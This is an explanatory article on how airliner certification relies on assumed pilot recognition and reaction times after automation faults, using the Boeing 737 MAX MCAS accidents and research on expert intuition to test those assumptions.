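# Can aircraft designers rely on pilots to diagnose unexpected automation behaviour?

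## What do designers assume a pilot will do when a system fails?

Pilots share control of a modern airliner with automatic systems. An autopilot can hold height and heading, an autothrust system sets engine power, and less visible functions adjust the trim, the tail setting that lets the aircraft fly level without anyone pushing or pulling on the controls. Any of these can fail. It may stop working, or keep running but do the wrong thing, perhaps because a sensor gave it a false reading. Engineers have to decide in advance how much of the resulting trouble the aircraft should handle and how much they can leave to the pilots.

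That decision is part of a legal process. A government authority must certify an airliner's design before the aircraft may carry passengers. In the United States, the manufacturer, whom the rules call the applicant, must show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the aircraft meets the regulations known as Part 25. One of them, § 25.1309, covers systems and equipment in general, and European rules have a counterpart with the same number. In showing compliance, the applicant states what the pilots will notice and do after a failure, and how soon. Each of these statements is a pilot response assumption.

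Public dispute over these assumptions began after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that the pilots' responses to a misbehaving automatic function did not match the ones Boeing had assumed.

### Noticing, diagnosing, choosing, acting

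Suppose the autopilot starts rolling the aircraft to the left without a command. The pilot must first notice the roll from the motion, the instruments or an alert. The pilot must then diagnose it, which means working out whether the autopilot or something else, such as a failed engine, is causing it. Finally, the pilot must choose a procedure, usually from a checklist that includes some memorized steps, and carry it out.

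Certification guidance divides this sequence into two timed intervals, with no separate interval for diagnosis. Recognition time runs from the start of the failure until the pilot realises that action is needed. Reaction time runs from then until the pilot begins the corrective action.

Often this does no harm, because the pilot can deal with the fault without knowing its cause. For example, a pilot who feels the aircraft roll can disconnect the autopilot and level the wings, whatever went wrong inside it. Faults are harder to handle when the right action depends on the cause, because the pilot then has to diagnose the fault and choose a procedure within the reaction time.

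### How a functional hazard assessment works

How much depends on the pilot's response varies with the severity of the failure, which engineers determine in a functional hazard assessment. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its current guidance on § 25.1309, describes the method. Engineers list the functions of the aircraft and of each system, then consider what would happen if each function stopped or worked incorrectly, allowing for the phase of flight and bad weather. They assign a severity class based on the effects on the aircraft, the pilots and everyone else aboard. They do this before a detailed design exists because the class sets the target that the design must meet. As the NTSB pointed out, the class also drives the requirements for pilot procedures and training.

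| Severity class | Effect on the aircraft and the people aboard | Effect on the pilots | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; some discomfort | Slightly more work | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | Significantly more work | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injuries to a few people | So much work that nobody can rely on them to do their tasks accurately or completely | About 1 in 10 million |
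| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Death or incapacitation | About 1 in 1 billion, and no single failure may cause it |

A fifth class, for failures with no effect on safety, has no target, and applicants need not show by calculation that they meet the target for minor failures. The probabilities are averages over the whole life of every aircraft of a type. A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, log 75 million hours in total. A fleet of that size could have about 750 failures at the maximum rate allowed for major failures, and seven or eight at the maximum rate for hazardous ones. At the catastrophic limit the expected number is 0.075, so such a failure should probably never happen in that fleet.

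The FAA began assessing failures numerically in 1982, when designers were adding safety-critical functions faster than purely qualitative methods could handle. It still treats the numbers as a supplement to engineering judgement. A separate, older rule covers single failures. Designers must assume that any one component will fail on any given flight, however reliable it is, and must show that the aircraft survives. Components that can fail together from a common cause count as one, so two air data probes that ice over in the same cloud are a single failure.

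### The same fault with and without the pilot

A hypothetical airliner has an automatic trim function that relies on one sensor. Once in 100,000 flight hours, the sensor gives a badly false reading, which makes the function drive the nose down and keep driving it down.

If the pilots do not intervene, the aircraft dives into the ground. The failure is therefore catastrophic, and the design breaks both rules because a single failure causes the disaster and does so ten thousand times more often than they allow. The obvious remedy is to add a second sensor and a comparator that switches the trim function off when the two disagree. The aircraft would then dive only if both sensors went wrong in the same way at the same time. If the sensors are independent, the chance of that in any given hour is about 1 in 10 billion, which is low enough.

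The comparator itself might have failed weeks ago without anybody noticing. When one of two failures can stay hidden like this, the FAA calculates that if the visible failure occurs once in 100,000 hours, the chance that the hidden one is already present must be no more than 1 in 10,000. The comparator therefore needs to test itself regularly. Before relying on that limit, the applicant must show that a further layer of protection would be impractical. The catastrophic rating has therefore led to a second sensor, a comparator, a self-test, and analysis to prove that the parts are independent.

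When the analysis includes the pilots again, the applicant argues that they will feel the nose drop, pull back on the controls and switch off the trim within a few seconds. On that assumption, the aircraft loses some height and the pilots are briefly busy, which counts as a major failure. The limit for major failures is about 1 in 100,000 hours and the ban on single failures does not apply to them, so the original design passes with its one sensor and no comparator.

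A failure falls into the intermediate class, hazardous, if struggling with the controls would leave the pilots too busy to do their other work reliably. The limit for this class is 1 in 10 million. The single sensor fails 100 times too often to meet it, so the designer would in practice need a second source of information, although no rule against single failures requires one. How much hardware the aircraft needs therefore depends heavily on a judgement of how well the pilots will cope.

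The FAA calls the pilots' response an "alleviating factor". To rely on it, the applicant must verify that the system gives the indication pilots are meant to act on, that pilots will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act successfully and in time. Engineers are to consult pilots and human-factors specialists on these points. The applicant may not use the pilots' response as a substitute for proper system design.

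The applicant does not have to estimate the probability of crew error, because the agency regards such estimates as not feasible at present. If the pilots can recognise the indications and the actions do not overload them, the analyst may assume that they will carry out the actions satisfactorily. The calculation therefore includes a failure rate for every sensor, but the pilot's is in effect zero.

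The invented airliner's sensor fails once in 100,000 hours. If one crew in a hundred then failed to recover, fatal dives would occur once in 10 million hours, a hundred times the catastrophic limit. To stay within the limit, no more than one crew in 10,000 could fail. The agency has a decent reason for leaving out the rate at which crews fail to recover, since nobody knows how to estimate it with any confidence and a made-up number might be worse than none, but staying within the limit still depends on that rate.

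Real assessments follow the same pattern. MCAS, a function on the 737 MAX, moved the tail's horizontal stabilizer to push the nose down when a sensor reported a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). According to the NTSB, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond in time and rated the hazard as major.

### Why regulators give pilots credit

Certification rules can reasonably count on pilot action, because pilots do recover from failures. Otherwise, the rules would have to require the level of redundancy used to prevent catastrophic failures for every function whose malfunction a competent person can stop with one switch. That would add parts, wiring and software, all of which can fail too. The FAA requires applicants to treat the loss of a failure warning as a separate failure, and to assess false warnings as well. An automatic recovery function would need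 at least the same scrutiny, because it would sometimes operate when nothing was wrong.

Engineers also cannot write an automatic recovery for a situation they have not thought of. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of highly integrated systems may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the states that a system and its neighbours might enter. Only a pilot might be able to improvise a recovery from a state that nobody anticipated. Whether pilots do so reliably is a separate question, but the argument for keeping them involved requires only that their intervention be better than none, since these cases have no automatic recovery.

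Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the NTSB, led an international team that examined the certification of the 737 MAX. In his letter at the front of the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), he wrote that the existing standards on pilot response had served the industry well for decades, and put the worldwide five-year average at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. This safety record is real evidence for the standards, but it is imprecise. The accident rate also reflects engines, weather forecasting, air traffic control and training, and it doesn't show how often crews met a fault of the kind that the assumptions cover, or how quickly they dealt with it.

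Regulators also limit what they expect of the pilot. Another rule, § 25.672, requires that pilots be able to counter the first effects of a failure in a stability system without exceptional skill or strength. Where time is very short, designers have sometimes automated the entire response. Haworth, Feary and Mumaw's *Response Timing*, a paper on low-airspeed warnings from NASA's Ames Research Center, lists as examples automatic avoidance of other aircraft, automatic rudder after an engine failure, and automatic braking.

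Hart's team wanted designs that remove hazards first and rely less on pilot action, but it did not propose to abolish credit for pilots either. The sharper disagreement is over how many seconds a designer may allow for a pilot to respond, and how anyone knows that the figure is right.

### Where the seconds come from

Paragraph (g) of *14 C.F.R. § 25.1329*, the rule on autopilots and related equipment, requires that a malfunction not produce hazardous loads or a hazardous deviation from the flight path, assuming the pilot begins corrective action "within a reasonable period of time". The rule gives no figure for that period. The FAA gives figures in *AC 25.1329-1C, Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2* (2014), an advisory circular on acceptable ways to comply with the rule. The agency still lists the circular as active.

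The numbers are part of a test procedure. Testers introduce a fault, in flight or in a simulator, at the worst combination of weight, balance, speed, height and power. The test pilot lets the fault run for a set delay before recovering, and must be able to recover without dangerous manoeuvres or excessive force on the controls.

For a hardover, a fault that drives a control abruptly towards its limit, the FAA sets the recognition time at not normally less than one second. The clock for the reaction time then starts, and its length depends on how closely the pilot is likely to be watching:

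- three seconds in climb, cruise, descent and holding;
- one second in manoeuvring flight and on approach;
- no delay in the last moments of landing, below about 80 feet.

In cruise the two intervals add up to four seconds, and on approach to two.

The circular sets no standard recognition time for a slowover, a gentler fault in which the aircraft drifts off its path. Instead, the applicant and the FAA agree on a cue, such as an altitude alert or a visible deviation on an instrument. The agency concedes that in cruise a slow sideways motion may go unrecognised "for a significant period of time". The circular's one-second figure was therefore never meant to cover every kind of failure.

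Similar delays apply under the FAA's *Flight Test Guide for Certification of Transport Category Airplanes* (2018), known as AC 25-7D, which describes methods for certification flights. After a failure, the pilot may have to push or pull hard on the controls to hold the aircraft on its path. The guide's previous edition, in force when Boeing assessed the 737 MAX and quoted by the NTSB, assumed that the pilot "will take immediate action" to relieve such forces, for instance by re-trimming, so they would not last long enough to cause fatigue.

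The rule on how the aircraft handles when the trim is wrong, § 25.255, also uses three seconds. Testers set the trim off by the amount that the trim motor would move it in that time, then check that the aircraft remains controllable. For the 737 MAX, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, this came to 0.6 units, from three seconds at 0.2 degrees per second. The rule is meant to cover upsets in jet aircraft, and the three seconds allow for the mis-trim that could build up before the pilot reacts. The review team doubted that the same allowance suits an automatic trim system that can run away. That would depend largely on how fast the system moves the trim and whether anything in the cockpit alerts the pilots.

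The Joint Authorities Technical Review traced the three-second reaction time back at least as far as an autopilot circular of July 1968. Pilots then had reason to watch their autopilots constantly, and they did. Autopilots have since become far more reliable, and cockpits now alert pilots to many problems, so pilots watch less closely. Haworth and colleagues had a similar suspicion about fixed delay times in general, including those in AC 25-7D. They thought some might be based on outdated regulations and on aircraft that pilots flew mostly by hand, whereas pilots now use the autopilot more than 90 percent of the time. Such test techniques probably persist because they worked in the past. The NASA authors asked the FAA and the industry to provide the source and reasoning behind each number.

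### Test pilots and line pilots

A fixed delay makes sense in a flight test because a skilled pilot who knows the fault is coming would otherwise respond at once, and the aircraft would look more forgiving than it is. The test pilot therefore may not begin recovery until three seconds after recognising the fault, so the aircraft must tolerate at least that much inaction.

According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, applicants seem to have turned the minimum delay for the test into a design assumption that an airline pilot will respond correctly within four seconds of a malfunction. The review team illustrated the reasoning with MCAS, which moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second. In four seconds the stabilizer would move a little over one degree, which should give the pilot no trouble. This reasoning depends on the pilot responding within four seconds.

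Hart's team looked for studies supporting the FAA's recognition and reaction times, found none, and could not establish what the times were based on. This does not prove the times wrong, and the team had only about five months for a review that covered much besides response times. But the studies they did find suggest that the times are too short. In several FAA experiments, general aviation pilots, who fly outside the airlines, took many seconds and sometimes many minutes to recognise a malfunction and respond. In a NASA study, working airline pilots also took substantially longer than the guidance allows, even when they expected the event, which answers much of the objection that airline pilots train harder and fly more. Accident reports show delays too, but they are weaker evidence because crews that react in two seconds seldom end up in them.

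The Joint Authorities Technical Review also noted that applicants must justify assuming a recognition time of less than one second but need not justify assuming exactly one second, even for a subtle fault or one that the automation conceals by compensating for it until it no longer can. The team concluded that recognition and reaction times may vary with the malfunction, the circumstances, the action required and the individual pilot. If that is right, no single figure suits every case. Haworth and colleagues proposed measuring how long real crews take and designing for the slow end of the range, the 95th percentile, arguing that a design based on the average crew leaves roughly half of all crews too slow.

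Measurement of that kind would have to involve line pilots, who fly ordinary airline services and don't expect anything to break on a given day. A test pilot evaluating a malfunction knows beforehand which one it will be and what to do about it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review called the difference between the two situations substantial, and warned that guidance suited to test flights may not suit routine ones. A pilot normally has to complete four steps: notice the problem, diagnose it, choose a procedure and act. The test pilot has little to notice and only has to act, at a time fixed in advance. Such a test can establish that the aircraft is still recoverable after four seconds, but not whether a line pilot will have started recovering by then.

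An applicant who wants to make that second claim needs other evidence, but for a long time nobody had specified what kind. Human-factors specialists from aircraft manufacturers and avionics suppliers wrote *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023) for the General Aviation Manufacturers Association. They reported that hazard assessments routinely include assumptions about crew behaviour, but that no guidance material explained how to validate them.

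## What did the two 737 MAX accidents show about these assumptions?

Boeing used a simulator to test how pilots would respond to an MCAS failure, but the failure it simulated was simpler than the one three airline crews later faced. Much of the difference came from how MCAS behaved when a faulty sensor kept reporting a high angle of attack.

### How MCAS worked

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous model, the 737 Next Generation. According to the NTSB, Boeing found during early design that the new engines and their housings pushed the nose up at high angles of attack and medium Mach numbers (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound). Boeing made some aerodynamic changes and added MCAS. It built MCAS as an extension of speed trim, an older 737 function that adjusts the stabilizer while the pilots fly by hand. MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down in abnormal, nose-high manoeuvres,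 which made the control column heavier to pull as the angle of attack increased.

The fullest account of its logic is in the final report on Lion Air flight 610, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). KNKT is Indonesia's transport accident investigator. The aircraft has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose and two flight control computers. On any given flight only one computer runs MCAS, and it uses only the sensor on its own side. The left computer takes the first flight after power-up, and the two then alternate. From that single reading, MCAS worked as follows:

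1. It became active when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted and the reading exceeded a threshold, which varied with Mach number.
2. It moved the stabilizer nose-down by an amount that depended on the angle of attack and the Mach number.
3. If the reading then dropped far enough, it moved the stabilizer back to where it had been.
4. If a pilot pressed the electric trim switches on the control wheel, it stopped, and the pilot could reverse the movement.
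5. Five seconds after the pilot finished trimming, it reset. If the reading was still high, it issued a new nose-down command.

In a real nose-high manoeuvre, the angle would fall and the cycle would end at the third step. If the sensor was stuck at a high value, the measured angle would not fall, so the cycle could continue for as long as the flaps stayed up, the autopilot stayed off and the trim motor had power.

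KNKT explains that the designers of the reset expected crews to trim all the way back to neutral each time. If a pilot reversed only part of the movement, the next command would add to the remaining nose-down trim. MCAS also moved the stabilizer at about 0.27 degrees per second, while the pilots' switches moved it at only about 0.2 with the flaps up, so a pilot needed more than 13 seconds to cancel a ten-second command.

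MCAS first covered only medium Mach numbers. In March 2016, during development, Boeing extended it to low Mach numbers to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall with the flaps up. The stabilizer has less effect at low speed, so MCAS had to move it further. On Lion Air 610, the first MCAS command ran for about ten seconds and moved the stabilizer 2.3 degrees, out of a total range of about 17.

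Every 737 has switches under the control columns that cut off electric trim when it opposes the pilot, so pulling back stops nose-down trim. MCAS could not have worked with this cutoff, because a pilot in a nose-high manoeuvre is usually pulling back. Boeing therefore disabled the cutoff for a backward pull while MCAS was active, which meant that a pilot's most natural response to a dropping nose would no longer stop the trim.

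### What Boeing assumed and tested

The NTSB lists four assumptions that Boeing used in assessing MCAS hazards:

- Pilots will readily recognise an uncommanded input and can counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- Countering it will not take exceptional skill or strength.
- The pilot will act immediately to reduce any increased control force, by re-trimming or by changing the configuration or flight conditions.
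- Trained crews will follow their memorized procedures to deal with the failure.

Boeing told the NTSB that it used these assumptions for flight controls on all its models. The assumptions also matched FAA rules and guidance. The company concluded from them that pilots would notice the turning trim wheel, the changing flight path or the heavier column, and could return to level flight using the column alone. If the nose-down trim continued, Boeing expected pilots to recognise a runaway stabilizer and follow the procedure for one. Boeing rated the hazard as major, so a single sensor was enough.

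The simulator tests partly supported that rating. Boeing's engineers moved the stabilizer at the rate and for the duration of an MCAS command. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and watched the nose drop. According to KNKT, the testers let the movement reach its limit and go beyond it before the pilots intervened, and the pilots could still recover with the column alone. Boeing repeated the assessment after the 2016 change, and pilots rated a full command at low Mach as only minor. The overall rating stayed at major because it was already based on the more serious high-Mach case. Both accidents occurred within minutes of take-off, in conditions much closer to the low-Mach case.

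Boeing's simulator tests did not include a false angle-of-attack reading because, the company told the NTSB, it wanted to know how pilots responded to the stabilizer movement, whatever had caused it. In the real aircraft, the false reading also corrupted the airspeed and altitude shown on one side of the cockpit and set off a stall warning. Pilots in the simulator had only one symptom to deal with, and it was clearly a trim problem.

 

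*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the outcome catastrophic. One slow response is weak evidence of how often pilots respond slowly, but it shows what can happen when they do. The same failure was major if the pilot acted within about four seconds and catastrophic if the pilot took more than ten. If Boeing had treated ten seconds as a plausible response time, the rules would not have allowed a design that relied on one sensor.

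The committee also reports that Boeing considered an indicator light for MCAS and rejected it. Whether the light would have helped depends on what would have triggered it. On the accident flights, MCAS was working as programmed but receiving false input, so a light that signalled faults within MCAS might have stayed off unless something compared the two sensors.

The aircraft was already supposed to display an AOA DISAGREE message when its two angle-of-attack sensors differed by at least ten degrees for ten seconds. KNKT found that the software showed this message only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which about 20 percent of airlines had bought. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety and planned to correct it in 2020. Lion Air had not bought the display, so its crews never saw the message. The checklist for the message gave pilots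 no action to take and would not have told them about MCAS, but it would have explained why their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. The House committee took that as a reason to criticise the regulations, since a compliant aircraft had crashed twice in less than five months.

### The same fault on three flights

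On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX that had been showing speed and altitude faults. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, but the installation test did not reveal the error. One crew flew the aircraft to Jakarta that night, and another took off in it the next morning as flight 610. The following March, the reading from the left angle-of-attack sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after lift-off.

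The table combines the NTSB's account of the three flights, KNKT's timings for flight 610, and a Seattle Times report on when the Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches, which disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor.

| | Lion Air, Denpasar to Jakarta | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between sensors | About 20° | About 20° | About 59° |
| Other warnings | Stick shaker, airspeed and altitude disagreement, feel pressure light | Stick shaker, airspeed and altitude disagreement, feel pressure light | Stick shaker, airspeed and altitude disagreement, master caution |
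| First MCAS command | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Pilot's first nose-up trim | Countered the command | About 11 seconds after the command began | About 12 seconds after the command began |
| Cutout switches | Used after several commands | Never used | Used about 35 seconds after MCAS took over |
| Outcome | Landed in Jakarta | Crashed; 189 people died | Crashed; 157 people died |

The stick shaker vibrates the control column to warn that the wing is close to stalling. On all three flights it started around lift-off, well before MCAS could act, as MCAS was inactive while the flaps were extended. The crews therefore had to explain a stall warning and conflicting instruments before they had any trouble with the trim.

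The first Lion Air crew worked out the problem partly by experiment. After countering several nose-down movements, the pilots noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain set the switches to CUTOUT, then back to NORMAL, and the problem returned almost at once. He set them to CUTOUT again, and the crew flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand. An off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit helped them.

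Little of what they had learned reached the next crew. KNKT found that the pilots reported some of the malfunctions after landing but left out the stick shaker and their use of the cutout switches. The cockpit recording from the next morning contains no discussion of the faults listed in the aircraft's log.

On flight 610, the captain asked for the memory items for unreliable airspeed about a minute after lift-off. He had read the instruments correctly, because his airspeed indication was unreliable. The first officer did not respond, and later said he could not find the checklist. He began reading it three minutes and 40 seconds after the captain's first request.

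By then MCAS had already acted once. The flaps fully retracted about two minutes into the flight, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down for ten seconds, and the aircraft lost about 600 feet. The captain called for the flaps to be extended again, and extending them disabled MCAS. Nobody on board could have known why that helped, because neither the flight manual nor the crew's training mentioned MCAS. About two minutes later the flaps went back up, with no discussion on the recording, and the nose-down commands resumed.

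Over the next five minutes, the crew countered all 21 MCAS nose-down commands listed in KNKT's timeline. MCAS trimmed nose-down for about a minute and a half in total. The pilots trimmed nose-up for about two minutes, roughly as long as they needed to offset it, because their trim moved more slowly. The captain then asked the first officer to take control. KNKT's account does not mention the captain explaining to him the trimming that had kept the aircraft level.

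The first officer trimmed too, but in short bursts. In the last minute of the recording, after saying that he had control, he applied about ten seconds of nose-up trim against about 24 seconds of nose-down trim. The trim setting fell from 5.4 units to 0.3, where zero is fully nose-down. He pulled with 65 pounds of force, then 82, then 93. The certification rules allow no more than 75 pounds for a brief two-handed pull in the tests they prescribe.

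### A correct diagnosis that came too late

The Ethiopian pilots had information that neither Lion Air crew had. Nine days after the first accident, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described how a false sensor reading could cause repeated nose-down trim. It told pilots to use the runaway stabilizer procedure and to leave the stabilizer trim switches at CUTOUT for the rest of the flight.

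The first MCAS command on flight 302 lasted nine seconds. About three seconds after it ended, the captain trimmed nose-up, but only enough to undo part of it. Five seconds later MCAS acted again. According to The Seattle Times, the stabilizer at one point reached 0.4 units, when 4.7 was right for level flight. The captain fully countered the second command, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first. The first officer then called out "stab trim cutout" twice, the captain agreed, and they switched off the stabilizer trim motor.

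That was the right diagnosis, and they made it in about 35 seconds amid a stall warning and false airspeeds. Their response stopped MCAS but also disconnected the electric trim switches, the quickest way to bring the nose back up. The pilots now had to hold the column back constantly and move the stabilizer by hand, using a wheel beside the throttles. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the Ethiopian preliminary report, the crew confirmed that the manual trim was not working. Air loads on the tail make the wheel harder to turn as speed rises, and the engines were still at take-off power.

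About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief nose-up trim inputs from the pilots. The motor must therefore have had power again, so the NTSB infers that the switches were probably no longer at CUTOUT. The inputs were too short to restore the trim. Five seconds later MCAS issued another command and the nose went down.

The order of the actions mattered as much as the diagnosis. If the crew had used the electric trim switches to return the stabilizer to neutral before cutting power to its motor, the aircraft would have been nearly balanced. The longer they spent working out the cause with the stabilizer in the wrong position, the harder the remaining task became.

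The two accident crews departed from Boeing's assumptions in nearly opposite ways. The captain of flight 610 kept re-trimming, consistent with the third assumption, but his crew never carried out the memorized procedure. The Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches, the central step of that procedure, but had not fully re-trimmed first. The crew that landed in Jakarta re-trimmed and used the switches.

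### How far were the crews responsible?

Some investigators and former officials think that the attention to Boeing has obscured how the pilots performed. A stabilizer that moves without a command is a runaway stabilizer, and 737 pilots already had a procedure for that. The procedure is to hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot and autothrottle, set the stabilizer trim switches to CUTOUT and trim by hand. It solved the problem when KNKT had crews follow it in an engineering simulator. Roger Cox, a retired NTSB investigator and former airline pilot, told Fortune (2018) that he wanted to know why one Lion Air crew could cope and the next could not.

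KNKT found that instructors had criticised the first officer of flight 610 in 2014 for failing to identify a checklist and in 2016 for difficulty controlling the aircraft by hand. An assessor had told the captain in 2017 that his teamwork needed to improve. In its final report, KNKT also criticised the two pilots for failing to coordinate their responses (Anchorage Daily News, 2019). Both were experienced, with more than 5,000 flying hours each.

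The argument over flight 302 was more public. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) gave MCAS activation as the only probable cause. The NTSB and its French counterpart, the BEA, then published separate comments, a step Flightradar24 called highly unusual. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* quotes the NTSB's view that "appropriate crew management of the event", using the procedures of the time, would have allowed the pilots to recover. The BEA's web page *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines* lists inappropriate crew actions alongside the damaged sensor and MCAS.

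John Lauber, a former NTSB member who later held senior safety posts at Delta Air Lines and Airbus, made a related complaint in AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*. He thought the Ethiopian investigators should have looked much harder at why the crew failed to take meaningful action. His criticism is fair even if the design was to blame, because investigators cannot explain what misled the pilots without examining the pilots' reasoning.

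In the pilots' defence, MCAS did not behave like a normal runaway stabilizer. Boeing expected crews to recognise continuous nose-down trim, but MCAS was intermittent and stopped whenever a pilot used the trim switches. The captain of flight 610 could see each correction work, but only for five seconds. A moving trim wheel was also normal, because the older speed trim function routinely turns it during take-off and climb. Pulling the column would have stopped the trim on an earlier 737, but it did not stop MCAS.

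Meanwhile, the other warnings pointed to other checklists. The stick shaker suggested a stall, and the disagreeing instruments called for the long unreliable airspeed procedure. Crews who re-enacted flight 610 in KNKT's simulator sessions found that procedure hard to get through while repeatedly countering MCAS and answering air traffic control. They also could not hold altitude with the column if they trimmed only in short bursts, because the stabilizer movement they left uncorrected added up. Boeing's conclusion that the column alone was enough therefore held for the event it tested but not for repeated MCAS commands. These crews knew what was wrong and had been told what to do, so a crew taken by surprise would probably have more difficulty.

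The Ethiopian investigators attributed the accident partly to missing information. According to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, their contributing factors include Boeing's failure to cover MCAS in training and to answer the airline's safety questions, when answers might have cleared up the crew's confusion. The FAA's directive somewhat weakens this argument for flight 302 because it described the failure in writing, but a written description is no substitute for practice in handling the failure.

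In 2019, the NTSB itself had made many of the arguments in the pilots' defense. It found that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for how multiple alerts could affect the crew's response. A single bad sensor had produced several warnings at once, and the pilots had no cockpit indication of which action to take first. None of the three crews, including the one that landed its plane, responded as Boeing had assumed.

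The agency's two positions are compatible. In 2022 it was judging whether a crew following the available procedures could have saved the aircraft, and the landing in Jakarta is good evidence that one could. In 2019 it was judging whether a manufacturer could count on crews to do so. A designer who relies on pilots to keep a single failure from becoming a catastrophe needs nearly all of them to succeed, including those with poor training records and those having a bad day. Evidence that the crews of the two lost aircraft performed below standard is therefore a reason to train pilots better, but it doesn't justify designers' assumption that pilots will prevent a catastrophe.

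Three flights are enough to reject the strongest version of that assumption. If each crew independently had a probability *p* of losing the aircraft, the chance of exactly two losses in three flights would be 3*p*²(1 − *p*). A single-sensor design of this kind would need a loss rate of about one in 10,000, which would make that chance 3 in 100 million. Even at a loss rate of one in 100, the chance would be only about 3 in 10,000.

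Three flights are too few to give a useful estimate of the true loss rate. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for two losses in three runs from about 9 percent to 99 percent, and even that understates the uncertainty. Two of the flights involved the same aircraft and sensor. The flight to Jakarta wasn't investigated until the aircraft crashed the next morning, so if a crew elsewhere had stopped MCAS within a few seconds, their flight might never have appeared in the record.

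Cox's question about the two Lion Air crews is even harder to answer. The crew that landed had an extra pilot in the cockpit, while the crew that crashed had a first officer with a history of trouble in training and a handover of control at a critical moment. With only one flight of each kind, nobody can separate the effect of skill from that of the extra pilot, or from luck in noticing the trim wheel.

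## When can an experienced pilot diagnose a fault by intuition?

A designer who expects the right response within about four seconds is relying on the pilot to know the answer from experience, because nobody can list several explanations for a dropping nose and weigh a procedure for each in that time. Research on experts shows that they often do know the answer almost at once.

### The case for trusting experience

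In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein studied how people make decisions when they have no time to compare options. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 firefighters, who had 23 years of experience on average, about a difficult fire that each had commanded. The interviews covered 156 points at which the commander could have acted differently. The researchers found any sign that the commander had compared two or more options at fewer than 12 percent of these points. At more than 80 percent, the commander had recognised the situation as a familiar type and done what usually works for that type.

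Klein (2008), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, describes recognition-primed decision making, in which an expert matches the situation to a pattern learned from experience. From the pattern, the expert knows which cues matter, what should happen next, which goals are realistic and what people normally do. The expert then imagines carrying out the usual action and does it if it would work. If it would nearly work, the expert adapts it or moves on to the next most typical action. Klein and others tested part of the model on chess players and found that the first moves the players thought of were much better than chance.

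The model gives designers a reasonable case for relying on pilots to diagnose faults. Klein names airline pilots among the professionals whom researchers in his field have studied. When a pilot feels the aircraft swing to one side just after take-off and sees the readings for one engine fall, the diagnosis and the procedure come to mind together, without the pilot listing possible causes. If all faults were like this, it would matter little that certification guidance has no separate interval for diagnosis.

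The fireground figures are based on what commanders remembered, and they show how the commanders decided, not how often they were right. Klein and colleagues acknowledged that introspection is an indirect measure with its own biases. They also had to infer many of the decision points, because the officers rarely saw themselves as choosing between alternatives.

The model has a slow branch as well as a fast one. When a situation is unfamiliar, or events contradict what the expert expected from the pattern, the expert stops to reassess and looks for more information. The model sets no limit on how long this takes, so a designer who allows pilots four seconds needs the fault to be one they already recognise.

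### Reliable cues and practice with feedback

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career demonstrating the errors that people, including experts, make when they trust their intuition. He and Klein expected to disagree about expertise, but found that they agreed on most of it (*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein, 2009). Both regard skilled intuition as a form of recognition, and they trust it only when the environment provides reliable cues to the situation and the person has learned those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

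Seniority alone satisfies neither condition. Kahneman and Klein think that expertise is normally patchy, so that an auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices and poor at spotting fraud. By the same reasoning, a captain with 15,000 flying hours can be an expert at landing in a crosswind and a beginner at diagnosing a particular sensor fault. The captain may not be able to tell which intuitions to trust, because a wrong one can feel as convincing as a right one.

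An engine failure at take-off meets both conditions well. Falling engine readings and a swing towards the failed engine are reliable cues. Pilots practise the failure in simulators, where they see straight away whether they have kept the aircraft under control. The main weakness of this training is that pilots usually know the failure is coming. In *The Skill Assumption* (2021), Van Paassen, Reitsma and colleagues warn that a pilot who expects an engine failure as the second exercise of the session may recognise the exercise instead of the failure.

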